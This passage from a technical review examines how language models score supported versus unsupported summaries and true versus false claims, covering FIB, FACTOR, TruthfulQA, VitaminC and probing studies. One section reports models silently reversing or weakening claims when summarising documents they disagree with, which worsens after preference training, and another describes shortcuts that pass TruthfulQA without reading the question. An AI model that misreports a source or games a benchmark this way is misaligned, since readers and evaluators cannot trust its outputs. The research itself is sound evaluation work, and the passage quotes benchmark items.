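On its own, the middle column understates how well BLOOM detected PEGASUS's errors and overstates how well it detected those of BLOOM-560m, a much smaller model from its own family. The first column shows that BLOOM's scores strongly favoured PEGASUS's writing, and an unsupported claim was often enough to overcome that advantage. The human summary usually scored higher than BLOOM-560m's even when both were supported, so much of the 92.7% had nothing to do with errors.

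The difference in the last column is positive for all seven summarisers, which is the best evidence in FIB that support affects BLOOM's scores. The comparison is imperfect because the supported and unsupported summaries come from different articles, and T5-large and BLOOM-560m seem to have produced only about 20 supported summaries each.

### How the score and the source of error interact

Tam and colleagues repeated the test with three other scores and three other kinds of unsupported summary. One kind came from FactCC, whose rules swap a detail or negate a verb. Another came from MFMA, in which a model fills in hidden parts of a summary. The researchers checked MFMA's output and kept only the unsupported summaries. The last kind was the references that had failed their check, before editing. These are BLOOM's results on XSum, with the supported model-written summaries in the bottom row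 for comparison:

| Other summary | Length-normalised PMI | PMI | Log-likelihood | Length-normalised log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, from the seven summarisers | 72.4% | 59.3% | 48.6% | 32.1% |
| Unsupported, from FactCC | 75.1% | 72.9% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Unsupported, from MFMA | 88.1% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Unsupported, unedited reference | 84.9% | 53.0% | 70.6% | 26.5% |
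| Supported, from the seven summarisers | 46.2% | 48.9% | 24.5% | 24.3% |

The researchers conclude from results like those in the top row that length-normalised PMI is best at distinguishing supported from unsupported summaries. Accuracy alone is weak evidence for that, because the bottom row shows that both kinds of log-likelihood are usually higher for a summariser's output even when it is supported, which lowers their accuracy for reasons unrelated to errors.

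We can allow for this by repeating the previous table's subtraction for each score. Averaged over the seven summarisers, the human summary's chance of winning rose when the other summary was unsupported by about 23 points with length-normalised PMI, 13 with plain PMI and 12 with plain log-likelihood. It fell by 2 points with length-normalised log-likelihood. These changes support the researchers' choice better than the raw accuracies do. Plain log-likelihood's scores did respond to support, although its 48.6% accuracy looks like guessing.

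On FactCC's errors, the scoring methods rank in the opposite order. Log-likelihood ranked 98.5% of the pairs correctly, and the researchers suspect this is because the edited sentences often read badly. PMI is less sensitive to awkward wording. With length-normalised PMI, BLOOM's accuracy was 83.4% on negated verbs, 72.1% on swapped names, 67.6% on numbers, 66.5% on pronouns and 60.0% on dates. The figures for numbers and dates are rough because the set contains few errors of those types.

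FactCC's artificial errors are not a good substitute for real errors from the summarisers. The larger T0 model had the highest accuracy of the 23 models on FactCC's errors (89.8%) but the lowest on the summarisers' errors (46.6%). BLOOM did about equally well on both, at 75.1% and 72.4%.

MFMA's errors were easier to rank correctly, possibly because heavy masking can produce summaries that hardly make sense. BLOOM ranked 95.0% of them correctly when BART had filled in the masked text and 79.6% when T5 had.

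The unedited reference summaries contain unsupported claims written by people, and results on them can depend heavily on the score used. BLOOM scored the edited version higher in 84.9% of pairs with length-normalised PMI but in only 26.5% with length-normalised log-likelihood. The PMI result shows that the article usually raised the probability of the edited summary's tokens more than that of the original's. The researchers describe accuracy of around 80% on these pairs as a sign that models tend to prefer supported summaries, but BLOOM still gave the original wording a higher probability per token in most pairs, even with the article in view.

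### Copied text

The results for CNN/DM look much worse. BLOOM scored the supported summary higher in only 9.6% of pairs, or 9.2% in the paper's more detailed results, and no model exceeded 17.7%. All the unsupported summaries in this part of FIB are copied from the article.

A summary made entirely of sentences copied from an article can still make an unsupported claim. One article reports that a stranger on a flight tried to choke a passenger called Oliver Minatel. A summary extracted from it begins with Minatel's account and continues, "the man kept trying to get out of his seat". In the article, "the man" is the stranger, but in the summary he appears to be Minatel, because the system left out the sentences that said who "the man" was.

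Tam and colleagues tested whether the models gave higher scores to the unsupported extracts because of their errors or because they were copied, by replacing them with supported extracts. BLOOM then scored the human summary higher in 10.8% of pairs, almost the same as before. The low accuracy therefore shows a strong preference for copied text, whether or not it is supported.

Models score a sentence higher when it appears word for word in the article because they can predict most of its tokens by continuing the passage they have already seen. The article raises the probability of those tokens far more than it raises the probability of a paraphrase, which increases both the sentence's likelihood and its PMI.

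Plain log-likelihood had the highest accuracy on these pairs, at 16.6% for BLOOM. The researchers suggest that it is less biased towards extracts than PMI. But length-normalised log-likelihood got only 1.8%, the lowest of the four, so the length of the extracts is a more likely explanation. Plain log-likelihood penalises long summaries, and length normalisation removes that penalty. Even the 16.6% is little evidence of a preference for supported claims, because plain log-likelihood scored the human summary higher just as often, in 16.7% of pairs, when the extract was supported.

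The preference for copied text is so strong that it could be hiding a weaker preference for supported claims. If nearly every extract scores far above the human summary, an error could noticeably lower an extract's score without changing the order. A better test would pair two extracts from the same article, one supported and one unsupported, so that both benefit from copying. FIB's collection contains both kinds.

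### Plausible additions

On XSum, the summaries that misled BLOOM did not have to repeat the article. One article concerns a $5 million prize for African leaders who govern well and then leave office. It says that there was no winner, for the fourth time in five years. FIB gives BLOOM these two summaries:

| Summary | Label |
|---|---|
| The prize from Ibrahim for good governance in Africa has gone unclaimed yet again. | Supported |
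| The winner of the prestigious Africa Leadership Prize has been announced by the African Union's executive committee. | Unsupported |

BLOOM gave the second summary the higher score, even though the article refutes it. The article names no winner, and the detail about the African Union is invented. But the second summary sounds like an ordinary news story about a prize, and the supported summary may have been at a disadvantage because "The prize from Ibrahim" is an awkward phrase.

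In another case, BLOOM gave a higher score to a summary that placed a statue's unveiling at a Manchester museum instead of in Timperley. The researchers note that the errors in their examples add new material that is false, rather than true but missing from the article. They published only two such examples and did not count how often each type of error misled the model, so we can't tell whether additions were harder than other errors.

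### A model's own errors

The seven summarisers also ranked the XSum pairs, including pairs with errors they had written themselves. The middle column below shows each model's accuracy on its own errors, using length-normalised PMI, and the last column shows the other six models' average accuracy on those errors.

| Writer of the errors | The writer's own accuracy | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|
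| BART-base | 24% | 58% |
| BART-large | 24% | 40% |
| distil-BART | 17% | 40% |
| PEGASUS | 23% | 37% |
| distil-PEGASUS | 20% | 42% |
| T5-large | 32% | 89% |
| BLOOM-560m | 53% | 96% |

Every model did much worse on its own errors than the other models did on average. The effect also seems to extend to closely related models. Distil-PEGASUS, a smaller version of PEGASUS, did slightly worse on PEGASUS's errors (18.9%) than PEGASUS did (22.8%).

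This is largely because Tam and colleagues had each summariser choose the most probable next token at every step. A summary written this way tends to have a very high average log-probability under the model that wrote it, which a human summary will rarely match. With length-normalised log-likelihood, the models correctly ranked at most 0.4% of the pairs that contained their own errors.

A model would probably rank its own supported summaries above the human ones too, although the researchers did not report that comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that a model scores its errors higher because they are errors. But a tester who takes all the unsupported claims from one model will make that model look worse than its competitors. It is fairer to take errors from several models and report the accuracy for each source separately, as FIB does in its detailed results.

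### Changing a number in the evidence

FIB keeps the article fixed and varies the summary. Other tests keep the claim fixed and change the evidence.

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested models on VitaminC, a dataset whose claims come with a Wikipedia sentence from before and after an edit. They selected 5,227 pairs in which a changed number makes the same claim true according to one version of the sentence and false according to the other. The models judged the claim true or false against each version separately, so the test measures how they label claims rather than how likely they find them.

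Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, got both verdicts right in 84.25% of pairs without any extra training on the task, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It gave the same verdict to both versions in at most about 16% of pairs, so its answers mostly followed the evidence. Its true accuracy may be a little higher, because about 6% of its answers were unreadable and the researchers counted those as errors.

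More training on fact-checking made this worse. Aarnes and Setty trained another copy of the model on real-world claims, after changing the numbers in many of them but not the evidence. This copy rejected 97.7% of true claims that such an edit had made false. But it classified both versions correctly in only 54.45% of the VitaminC pairs, and gave both the same verdict in about 45%.

The trained model's mistakes suggest why. It accepted "\$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than \$25 million". It seems to have learnt to check whether two numbers are close, which works when an edit moves the claim's number far from the evidence, but not when the claim sets a minimum and the evidence falls just short of it. A prompt that explained this mistake raised the both-correct accuracy to 69.16%, still well below the untrained model.

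Training on VitaminC's changed evidence instead raised it to 96.56%, and training on both kinds of data raised it to 97.15%. So the model could learn to follow changes on either side, but learning to follow changes on one side did not teach it to follow changes on the other. Some of the first trained model's disadvantage may come from answering immediately, as the trained versions did, whereas the original Qwen3-8B wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

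The same study also tested larger models on claims that had been edited to make them false. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74.0% of them overall, but only 17.0% of those whose number had been replaced by hash marks. Without the hash-mark claims, its rejection rate rises to roughly 87%. A claim with its number blanked out is hard to call supported but also strange to call false, so the 74.0% figure reflects the labels as much as the model.

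High accuracy on the VitaminC pairs doesn't show how a model handles evidence that is implausible or conflicts with what it learned in training. For example, a Wikipedia editor might update a film's earnings from one plausible figure to another, and the model may have learned neither figure, so nothing in its training would conflict with the evidence.

### Does the model accept what it is told?

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used probes to estimate how strongly a model internally represents a sentence as true. They tested Llama 2 at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning.

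In one of their examples, the evidence describes a picture of four children playing in some water, and the claim is that the children are wet. The researchers applied the probe to the claim without the evidence and then with it. They call the change in the probe's output the premise effect:

$$\text{premise effect} = p(\text{claim} \mid \text{evidence}) - p(\text{claim}).$$

They then replaced the evidence with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should change the score. Some probes react more strongly than others overall, so they divided any change by the premise effect to make the probes comparable. Suppose a probe gives the claim a score of 0.5 without evidence, 0.8 with the description of the children and 0.6 with an unrelated sentence. The premise effect is 0.3 and the unwanted change is 0.1, so the unrelated sentence had a third of the effect of the real evidence.

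The probes generally responded to the evidence, but irrelevant text often changed their outputs too. The kinds of errors varied with the model, the data and the layer probed. Adding an unrelated sentence is therefore a useful control in ranking tests as well. If it changes which claim scores higher, a change after adding real evidence may not be due to what the evidence says.

Schouten and colleagues also examined what happens when the evidence comes labelled as incorrect. One item asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and one of its premises is that New York is in the northern hemisphere. If the prompt calls this premise incorrect, a model can respond in two ways:

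- It can go along with the prompt, which removes a reason for answering "December".
- It can rely on what it learnt in training, in which case its estimate should be the same whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect.

The researchers measured departures from each pattern separately. No model could have zero errors on both measures, because the two patterns predict opposite results. Only the first pattern is right for a test of support, though we would want the second from a model meant to get the facts right.

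Finally, they changed the model's activations for the premise along the direction that the probe reads and observed the effect on the claim. The results suggest, more strongly than a probe alone could, that the model uses this direction to infer what follows from the premise.

### Evidence that the model believes is false

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested models on evidence that conflicts with what the models have learnt. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, with each document about 264 words long and presented as a report on a large study. The documents in a pair are identical except that one makes a claim that models agree with and the other makes a conflicting claim. For instance, one might report that a study found a vaccine safe, and the other that the study found it harmful. The models had to summarise each document, which means reporting what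 it says whether or not it is true.

Another language model judged the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the document's claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer. Rejecting the task, weakening the claim or correcting it within the summary counted as unfaithful. The gap is the share of faithful summaries for documents that models agree with, minus the share for documents they disagree with. A model that always summarized faithfully would have a gap of zero.

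All 22 models and training versions had a positive gap when asked directly for a summary, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap but still faithfully summarised 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with.

Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap grew from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion. In FIB, by contrast, larger models were usually slightly better at preferring supported summaries, but the two tests measure different things. FIB's articles seldom contradict what a model learned in training, and a larger model is more likely to have learned facts that contradict a false document.

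The gap also grew when developers trained models on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred response more probable than a rejected one. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a model with published training stages, the gap rose from 4.2 points before DPO to 31.2 after it. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries that silently reported the opposite of what the document said rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

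Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data penalises faithful summaries of harmful documents and that models generalise from this to other documents. But safety examples can't be the whole cause, because in a controlled training run without safety data, the stage before DPO produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5.

A control supports the idea that the models' own beliefs cause the failures. On subjects where models should have no firm belief, such as political and moral questions, every model summarised at least 86.6% of the documents faithfully when asked directly. If the documents' wording or format had caused the failures, the failures should have appeared there too.

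Asking the models to reason first often widened the gap. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often treated the documents as parody or a thought experiment, and it faithfully summarised only 10.3% of those it disagreed with. Its rate for documents it agreed with also fell, to 42.4%, so some of the failures reflect a general suspicion of the documents rather than disagreement with their claims.

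The term "unfaithful" also covers failures with different consequences. On the unsafe and socially sensitive documents, Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without saying so 1.3% of the time. A refusal is obvious to the reader and may be what the developer intended, while a reversal misleads the reader about the source.

The experiment measured written summaries, so it doesn't show how the models would have scored a supported claim against an unsupported one. A model might assign a high probability to "The study found the vaccine harmful" after reading the document but still refuse to write it. A tester could check this by scoring that sentence and "The study found the vaccine safe" after each version of the document. Comparing these scores before and after DPO would show whether preference training weakens the effect of the evidence on the scores or mainly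 changes what the model writes.

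## Without the evidence, do models score the true statement higher?

Without the evidence, a model can rely only on its training and any text before the claim. Models usually score the true statement higher when the false one was invented for the test, but the models of 2021 mostly did no better than guessing when the false one was a popular misconception. Most of the results come from two benchmarks, FACTOR, which uses invented errors, and TruthfulQA, which uses misconceptions.

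### How FACTOR makes its false sentences

Muhlgay and colleagues built FACTOR from documents that they treated as accurate. They took one sentence of at least ten words from each document and had InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, write false versions of it. The model under test reads all the text before the sentence and scores the original and three false versions separately. It gets the item right if the original has the highest length-normalised log-likelihood, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

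One original sentence says that a man named Donne, after completing his term as Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands, became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. It can go wrong in five ways:

| Error type | What changes | In the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person or thing | He became the Queen's Representative again. |
| Predicate | The action | He declined the position. |
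| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | He took the post in 1987. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "His term" becomes "her term". |
| Link | How two events are connected | He became Chief Justice before completing his term. |

InstructGPT had to write out each edit before the new sentence, which kept the changes small. An entailment model then filtered out any version that did not clearly contradict the original, and GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 110 million parameters, filtered out versions to which it assigned too low a probability. The researchers chose three false sentences per item from the remaining versions, of different types where possible.

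They made three datasets this way. One uses Wikipedia, one uses Reuters news, and one uses long answers to specialist questions in fields such as medicine and law. The researchers also checked a sample of the false sentences by hand:

| | Wikipedia | News | Specialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,994 | 1,036 | 236 |
| False sentences checked | 414 | 300 | 240 |
| Actually false | 97.6% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
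| Fluent | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Consistent with themselves | 87.4% | 87.3% | 83.8% |

The weakest result is for self-consistency. At least one in eight false sentences contradicts itself, such as one where a couple marries in 2010 and divorces in 2009.

### Size, retrieval and unseen facts

The researchers tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with up to 66 billion parameters. The best accuracy was 58.0% on Wikipedia (GPT-NeoX-20B), 68.1% on news (OPT-66B) and 55.9% on the specialist answers (OPT-30B). The specialist dataset is small, so the last figure has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points and isn't evidence that the specialist answers were harder than Wikipedia.

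These accuracies are harder to reach than the same accuracies on pairs, because a language model has to rank the true statement above three false ones instead of one. Under the normal model used earlier to compare tests, 58.0% with four options corresponds to about 78% with two.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Training data also mattered, since the GPT-Neo family led on Wikipedia and the OPT family led on news.

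None of the models had trained on the test documents, so their success must come from related documents in their training data or from the text before the sentence. The researchers suspect that the preceding text explains the higher scores on news. A news report describes one event, so its opening paragraphs can make some continuations much more plausible than others. FACTOR therefore measures both memory and inference. Isolating memory would require scoring the sentences again without the preceding text.

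Retrieval improved the accuracy of every GPT-Neo and OPT model tested on Wikipedia. After every eight tokens, a search program used the latest 32 tokens as a query to find a relevant Wikipedia document, then placed the result at the start of the model's input. The search excluded the articles used to make the test, so the models couldn't copy the original sentence. The gains were proportionally smaller than the perplexity improvements earlier work had reported for the same method. Retrieved text can make many words easier to predict without containing the fact in question.

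### The effect of filtering with GPT-2 Small

The fluency filter gave GPT-2 Small a particular influence over the test. The model scored each false sentence and the original without the preceding text, and a false sentence survived only if

$$\frac{\log P(c^-)}{|c^-|} > \frac{\log P(c^+)}{|c^+|} - 0.2.$$

Here $c^+$ is the original sentence, $c^-$ is the false version and $|c|$ is a sentence's length in tokens. The false sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 Small could be at most about 22% higher than the original's, but it could be lower by any amount. Suppose the original has an average log-probability of −3.0 per token and three false versions average −2.5, −3.1 and −3.6. The filter removes only the third, which GPT-2 Small scores well below the original, and keeps the first, which it scores above the original.

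The filter is reasonable because, without it, a model could score well by assigning low probability to clumsy sentences, even if it had learned no facts. But it also removes fluent false sentences that GPT-2 Small rates as unlikely, including some it rates that way because it has learned the relevant fact. This makes the test harder for GPT-2 Small, and probably for models that resemble it. Larger models resemble it less, so the filter may exaggerate the benefit of size. Accuracies on the unfiltered sentences would show by how much. A fairer filter would also remove false sentences that score more than 0.2 above the original, though the selection would still depend on one model.

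### Does FACTOR predict what models write?

Muhlgay and colleagues wanted a better measure of factual knowledge than perplexity, which also reflects how well a model predicts style and grammar. The two measures mostly agreed about which models were better, but not always:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | FACTOR on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |
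| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

In the first pair, FACTOR accuracy differs by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The second pair is a real disagreement, so the researchers compared the text that GPT-J and OPT-66B wrote.

The researchers took pairs of one true and one false sentence from the Wikipedia dataset and gave each model the text up to the point where the two sentences diverge. For the pair about Donne's refusal, for example, the model would continue from "After completing his term, he". For each model, they used 100 pairs it had ranked correctly and 100 it had ranked incorrectly, with three continuations per pair, for 1,200 continuations in all. They then judged whether each continuation stated the fact, contradicted it or did neither.

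More than half of the continuations did neither. Among the rest, these were the shares that stated the fact correctly:

| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model ranked correctly | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Pairs the model ranked incorrectly | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Weighted to match the whole dataset | 24.8% | 38.8% |

Both models wrote the truth more often when they had ranked the pair correctly. OPT-66B also wrote the truth more often overall than GPT-J, which its FACTOR accuracy would suggest but its perplexity wouldn't. But it is 11 times the size of GPT-J, so size alone would also have predicted this result. A comparison of two models can't establish that FACTOR is the better predictor in general.

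The weighted figures imply that GPT-J ranked about 78% of these pairs correctly and OPT-66B about 80%, so the difference in ranking accounts for no more than about one point of the 14-point gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row of the table. Among the pairs each model ranked correctly, OPT-66B was more likely to then write the fact. Each figure in that row is based on only about 100 relevant continuations, with up to three from the same pair, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

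Even when models ranked the true statement higher, most of their relevant continuations were false. This can happen because a correct ranking only requires the true sentence to score higher than one false sentence. When a model writes freely, thousands of other false continuations are possible, and together they can be more probable than the true one.

### When the false answer is a familiar one

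InstructGPT wrote FACTOR's false sentences, and hardly anyone has ever claimed, for example, that Donne declined to become Chief Justice. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) covers false claims that people do make, such as that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. A model that learns to predict such text better could become more likely to repeat the error.

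In the original multiple-choice test, the model sees a question and scores several true and false answers separately. Its truthfulness score is the true answers' share of the total probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a\ \text{false}} P(a \mid q)}.$$

If the true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the false ones have 0.05 and 0.02, the score is 0.03/0.10, or 30%. Later work calls this measure MC2. Another measure, MC1, is the share of questions on which a single true answer scores higher than every false one.

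None of the models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo and UnifiedQA families did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice test, and most did worse. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter member of the GPT-Neo family, was 12% less truthful than the family's 125-million-parameter model. On FACTOR, larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. These opposite trends make sense if larger models are better at learning both the facts and the myths in their training data.

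The choice of questions could also have caused the decline. For 437 of the 817 questions, the researchers kept only those that GPT-3 didn't consistently answer correctly, which could have selected questions with odd wording that happened to confuse it. Several further tests count against this as the main cause:

- GPT-Neo showed the same decline with size, although the researchers had not filtered the questions against it.
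- Changing one to three words turned the questions into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these.
- Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the results.

Lin and colleagues ran the trivia and paraphrase tests on answers the models wrote, so the results support the explanation for the rankings only indirectly. The tests also couldn't rule out weaknesses that involve the meaning of the questions but are unrelated to imitation.

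The decline soon ended, and large models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI began to improve with size on the multiple-choice test. The improvement was so slow that a straight-line projection put a version of InstructGPT with $10^{20}$ parameters at only 48%, against a human baseline of 95%. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that scores now seemed to rise with size even in base models. Models with further training did substantially better than base models of similar general ability, so the further training probably helps models avoid repeating misconceptions.

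### Picking the answer without the question

Many testers stopped scoring the answers separately and showed the model all of them at once, which let it compare them. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong, whatever the song is about.

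In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a few rules for comparing the answers could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, though the version he built reached about two-thirds. His rules eliminated answers that implied other answers and picked the "odd one out". Neither rule works when the model scores each answer without seeing the others, so this shortcut doesn't explain the original 2021 results.

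Evans and colleagues responded with a version that shows one true and one false answer, matched in format and length where possible. They found that models' scores on the old and new versions were closely correlated. Nearly all the models also scored higher with two options, which the researchers took as evidence that the extra options had not been revealing the answer. This second argument is weak because going from five or six options to two raises the chance level from about 20% to 50%, so a model could score higher on the new version even if it had used the shortcut on the old one.

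The two-option version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on questions held back from training. Some of this accuracy could come from real knowledge. For example, the answer "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" is a complete claim, and a model can identify it as false without the question.

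A simpler classifier rules out that explanation for at least part of the problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how often it contained negations or hedges. Without any factual information, their classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. On their project page, they report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

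This is partly because the natural reply to a misconception is often "No". But a model trained on these pairs can learn to favour negation instead of truth. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the wording typical of true ones. A Llama model trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right. It got 45.0% when trained instead on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, in which wording barely predicts the answer.

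These figures show what a model can learn by training on the benchmark, but they don't show that ordinary models use the same cues when tested. Fourteen models with published weights ranked similarly on the 476 cleaned pairs and on the full set, with a correlation of 0.915. The cues therefore don't seem to determine which models rank highest, although they could still raise every model's score.

### Scores for newer models

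Because most commercial models don't provide the probabilities that FACTOR needs, even recent papers tend to use small or old models. The experiments in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) use the first generation of Meta's Llama. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, tested two later generations:

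| Model | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, news | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 64.8% | 33.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 67.5% | 39.7% | 57.1% |

Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, comes very close to the best 2023 results from models with 20 billion and 66 billion. Some of this progress may not come from better general knowledge. FACTOR deliberately uses articles that the models first tested on it had not seen, but newer models could have trained on them.

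Li and colleagues also report that their method, which partly bypasses some of a model's layers, raised Llama 3's FACTOR accuracy by about one point on each dataset. That gain is similar to the standard error of a single result on the Wikipedia dataset and smaller than the standard error on the news dataset, so on these figures it could be due to chance. A paired comparison would be more precise, since Llama 3 answered the same items with and without the method.

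Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human accuracy on the two-option version of TruthfulQA by January 2025, while every open-weight model they tested had room to improve. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the test probably can't distinguish well between the best of them, especially since an outside checker disagreed with 7% of the true-or-false labels Lin and colleagues gave to answers in a sample of 100 questions.

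### Which kinds of fact cause errors?

FACTOR's error types would allow a detailed comparison, but Muhlgay and colleagues published only how common each type is, not how often models fell for it:

| Dataset | Entity | Predicate | Circumstance | Coreference | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 42.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| News | 48.0% | 31.3% | 16.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Specialist answers | 38.8% | 47.1% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

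Overall accuracy on FACTOR therefore mostly reflects errors about entities and actions. A model could fail on every link error in the Wikipedia dataset with little effect on its overall accuracy. A tester could measure accuracy for each error type by comparing the true sentence with one false sentence at a time. In the news and specialist datasets, the results for link and coreference errors would be imprecise because those datasets contain so few of these errors.

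The types also test different abilities. To tell whether Donne took his post in 1985 or 1987, a model must have learned the date in training or infer it from other dates in the text. A change from "his" to "her" may conflict with the previous sentence, so a model can detect it without having learned anything about Donne. The closest available results come from Tam and colleagues' tests that included the article, where BLOOM did best on negated verbs and worst on dates. These results may not hold without the article, when the model can't find the date there.

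Data on rare facts are similarly limited. Tests that check the facts a model chooses to write mostly cover common facts, and Muhlgay and colleagues took their facts from documents partly to avoid this. But they didn't report accuracy separately for rare and common facts. Models scored lower on Wikipedia than on news, which might be because the Wikipedia facts were rarer or because the preceding text was less helpful. A better test would match sentences for type and length and vary only how often their subject appears in the training data.

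### Statements a model cannot judge

A wrong ranking can mean that a model has learnt a falsehood or that it has never learnt the fact. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no basis for rejecting it.

To study this, the researchers wrote roughly 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true and some are false. Others, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", use invented names, so no model should have information for or against them. The researchers label these "neither", which is similar to "not mentioned" but depends on the model's knowledge rather than a supplied text.

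The researchers tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked for a verdict in a multiple-choice prompt, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, chose "false" too often. The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activations. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even though the probes could abstain.

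A probe trained on all three labels did much better. Its directions for "true" and "false" in a model's activations were not exact opposites, although they would be if the model represented truth on a single scale. When the researchers shifted the activations along the "true" direction, the probability of a statement's correct ending changed differently from that of a random ending of the same length. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's output in a way specific to correct endings.

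The third signal is harder to interpret. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters as well as an unknown city, so the probe could be detecting strange names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. Real but obscure places would make a better test, particularly if the tester could confirm that they were absent from the model's training data.

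A ranking test doesn't let a model answer "neither", so the model would still rank one of two claims about Staakess higher. Across many such pairs, a model that doesn't know the answers should have an accuracy near chance once other cues cancel out. If it has learnt a misconception, it should keep ranking the same false claim higher, even when the tester rewords both claims.

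## Do reward models and AI judges pick the supported claim?

Entailment models, reward models and AI judges are built to score or compare texts, so they might pick the supported claim more reliably than a language model's raw probabilities do. On one set of short pairs, accuracy rose from about two-thirds in 2019 to 85% in 2023. Results are more mixed on later tests, which use longer answers and stricter scoring.

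### Entailment models and word overlap

The short pairs come from Falke and colleagues, who built 373 triples from summaries of news articles. Each triple has a source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one covering the same content. They ran five entailment models on the triples and had crowdworkers do the same task.

| Ranker | Pairs ranked incorrectly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
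| DA | 42.6% |
| InferSent | 41.3% |
| SSE | 37.3% |
| BERT | 35.9% |
| ESIM | 32.4% |
| People | 16.1% |

ESIM's lead over BERT is about 13 pairs and could be due to chance. More surprisingly, BERT's general ability helped little. BERT beat SSE by about 10 percentage points on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test (83.6% to 73.7%), but by only 1.4 points here.

In a published example, the source sentence reports that the home built for Australia's former prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after he died. These are the probabilities of entailment that the models gave to two summaries of it:

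| Summary (paraphrased) | InferSent | DA | SSE | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: the Frasers were the people the house was built for | 34% | 86% | 54% | 94% | 99% |
| Incorrect: the purpose of building the house was inspection, the day after Fraser died | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

Only BERT ranked the pair correctly, and even BERT gave a probability close to 1 that the source entailed the false sentence. Falke and colleagues cite earlier findings that entailment models rely on shared words. That would explain why the false sentence scored so high, since all its words occur in the source. But all the words of the correct sentence occur there too, so overlap alone can't explain why four models scored the false one higher.

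### Using the rankings to choose summaries

If an entailment model ranks supported sentences higher, a developer could use it to pick the best of several candidate summaries. Falke and colleagues tried this. For a document $D$ and a candidate summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score was

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j),$$

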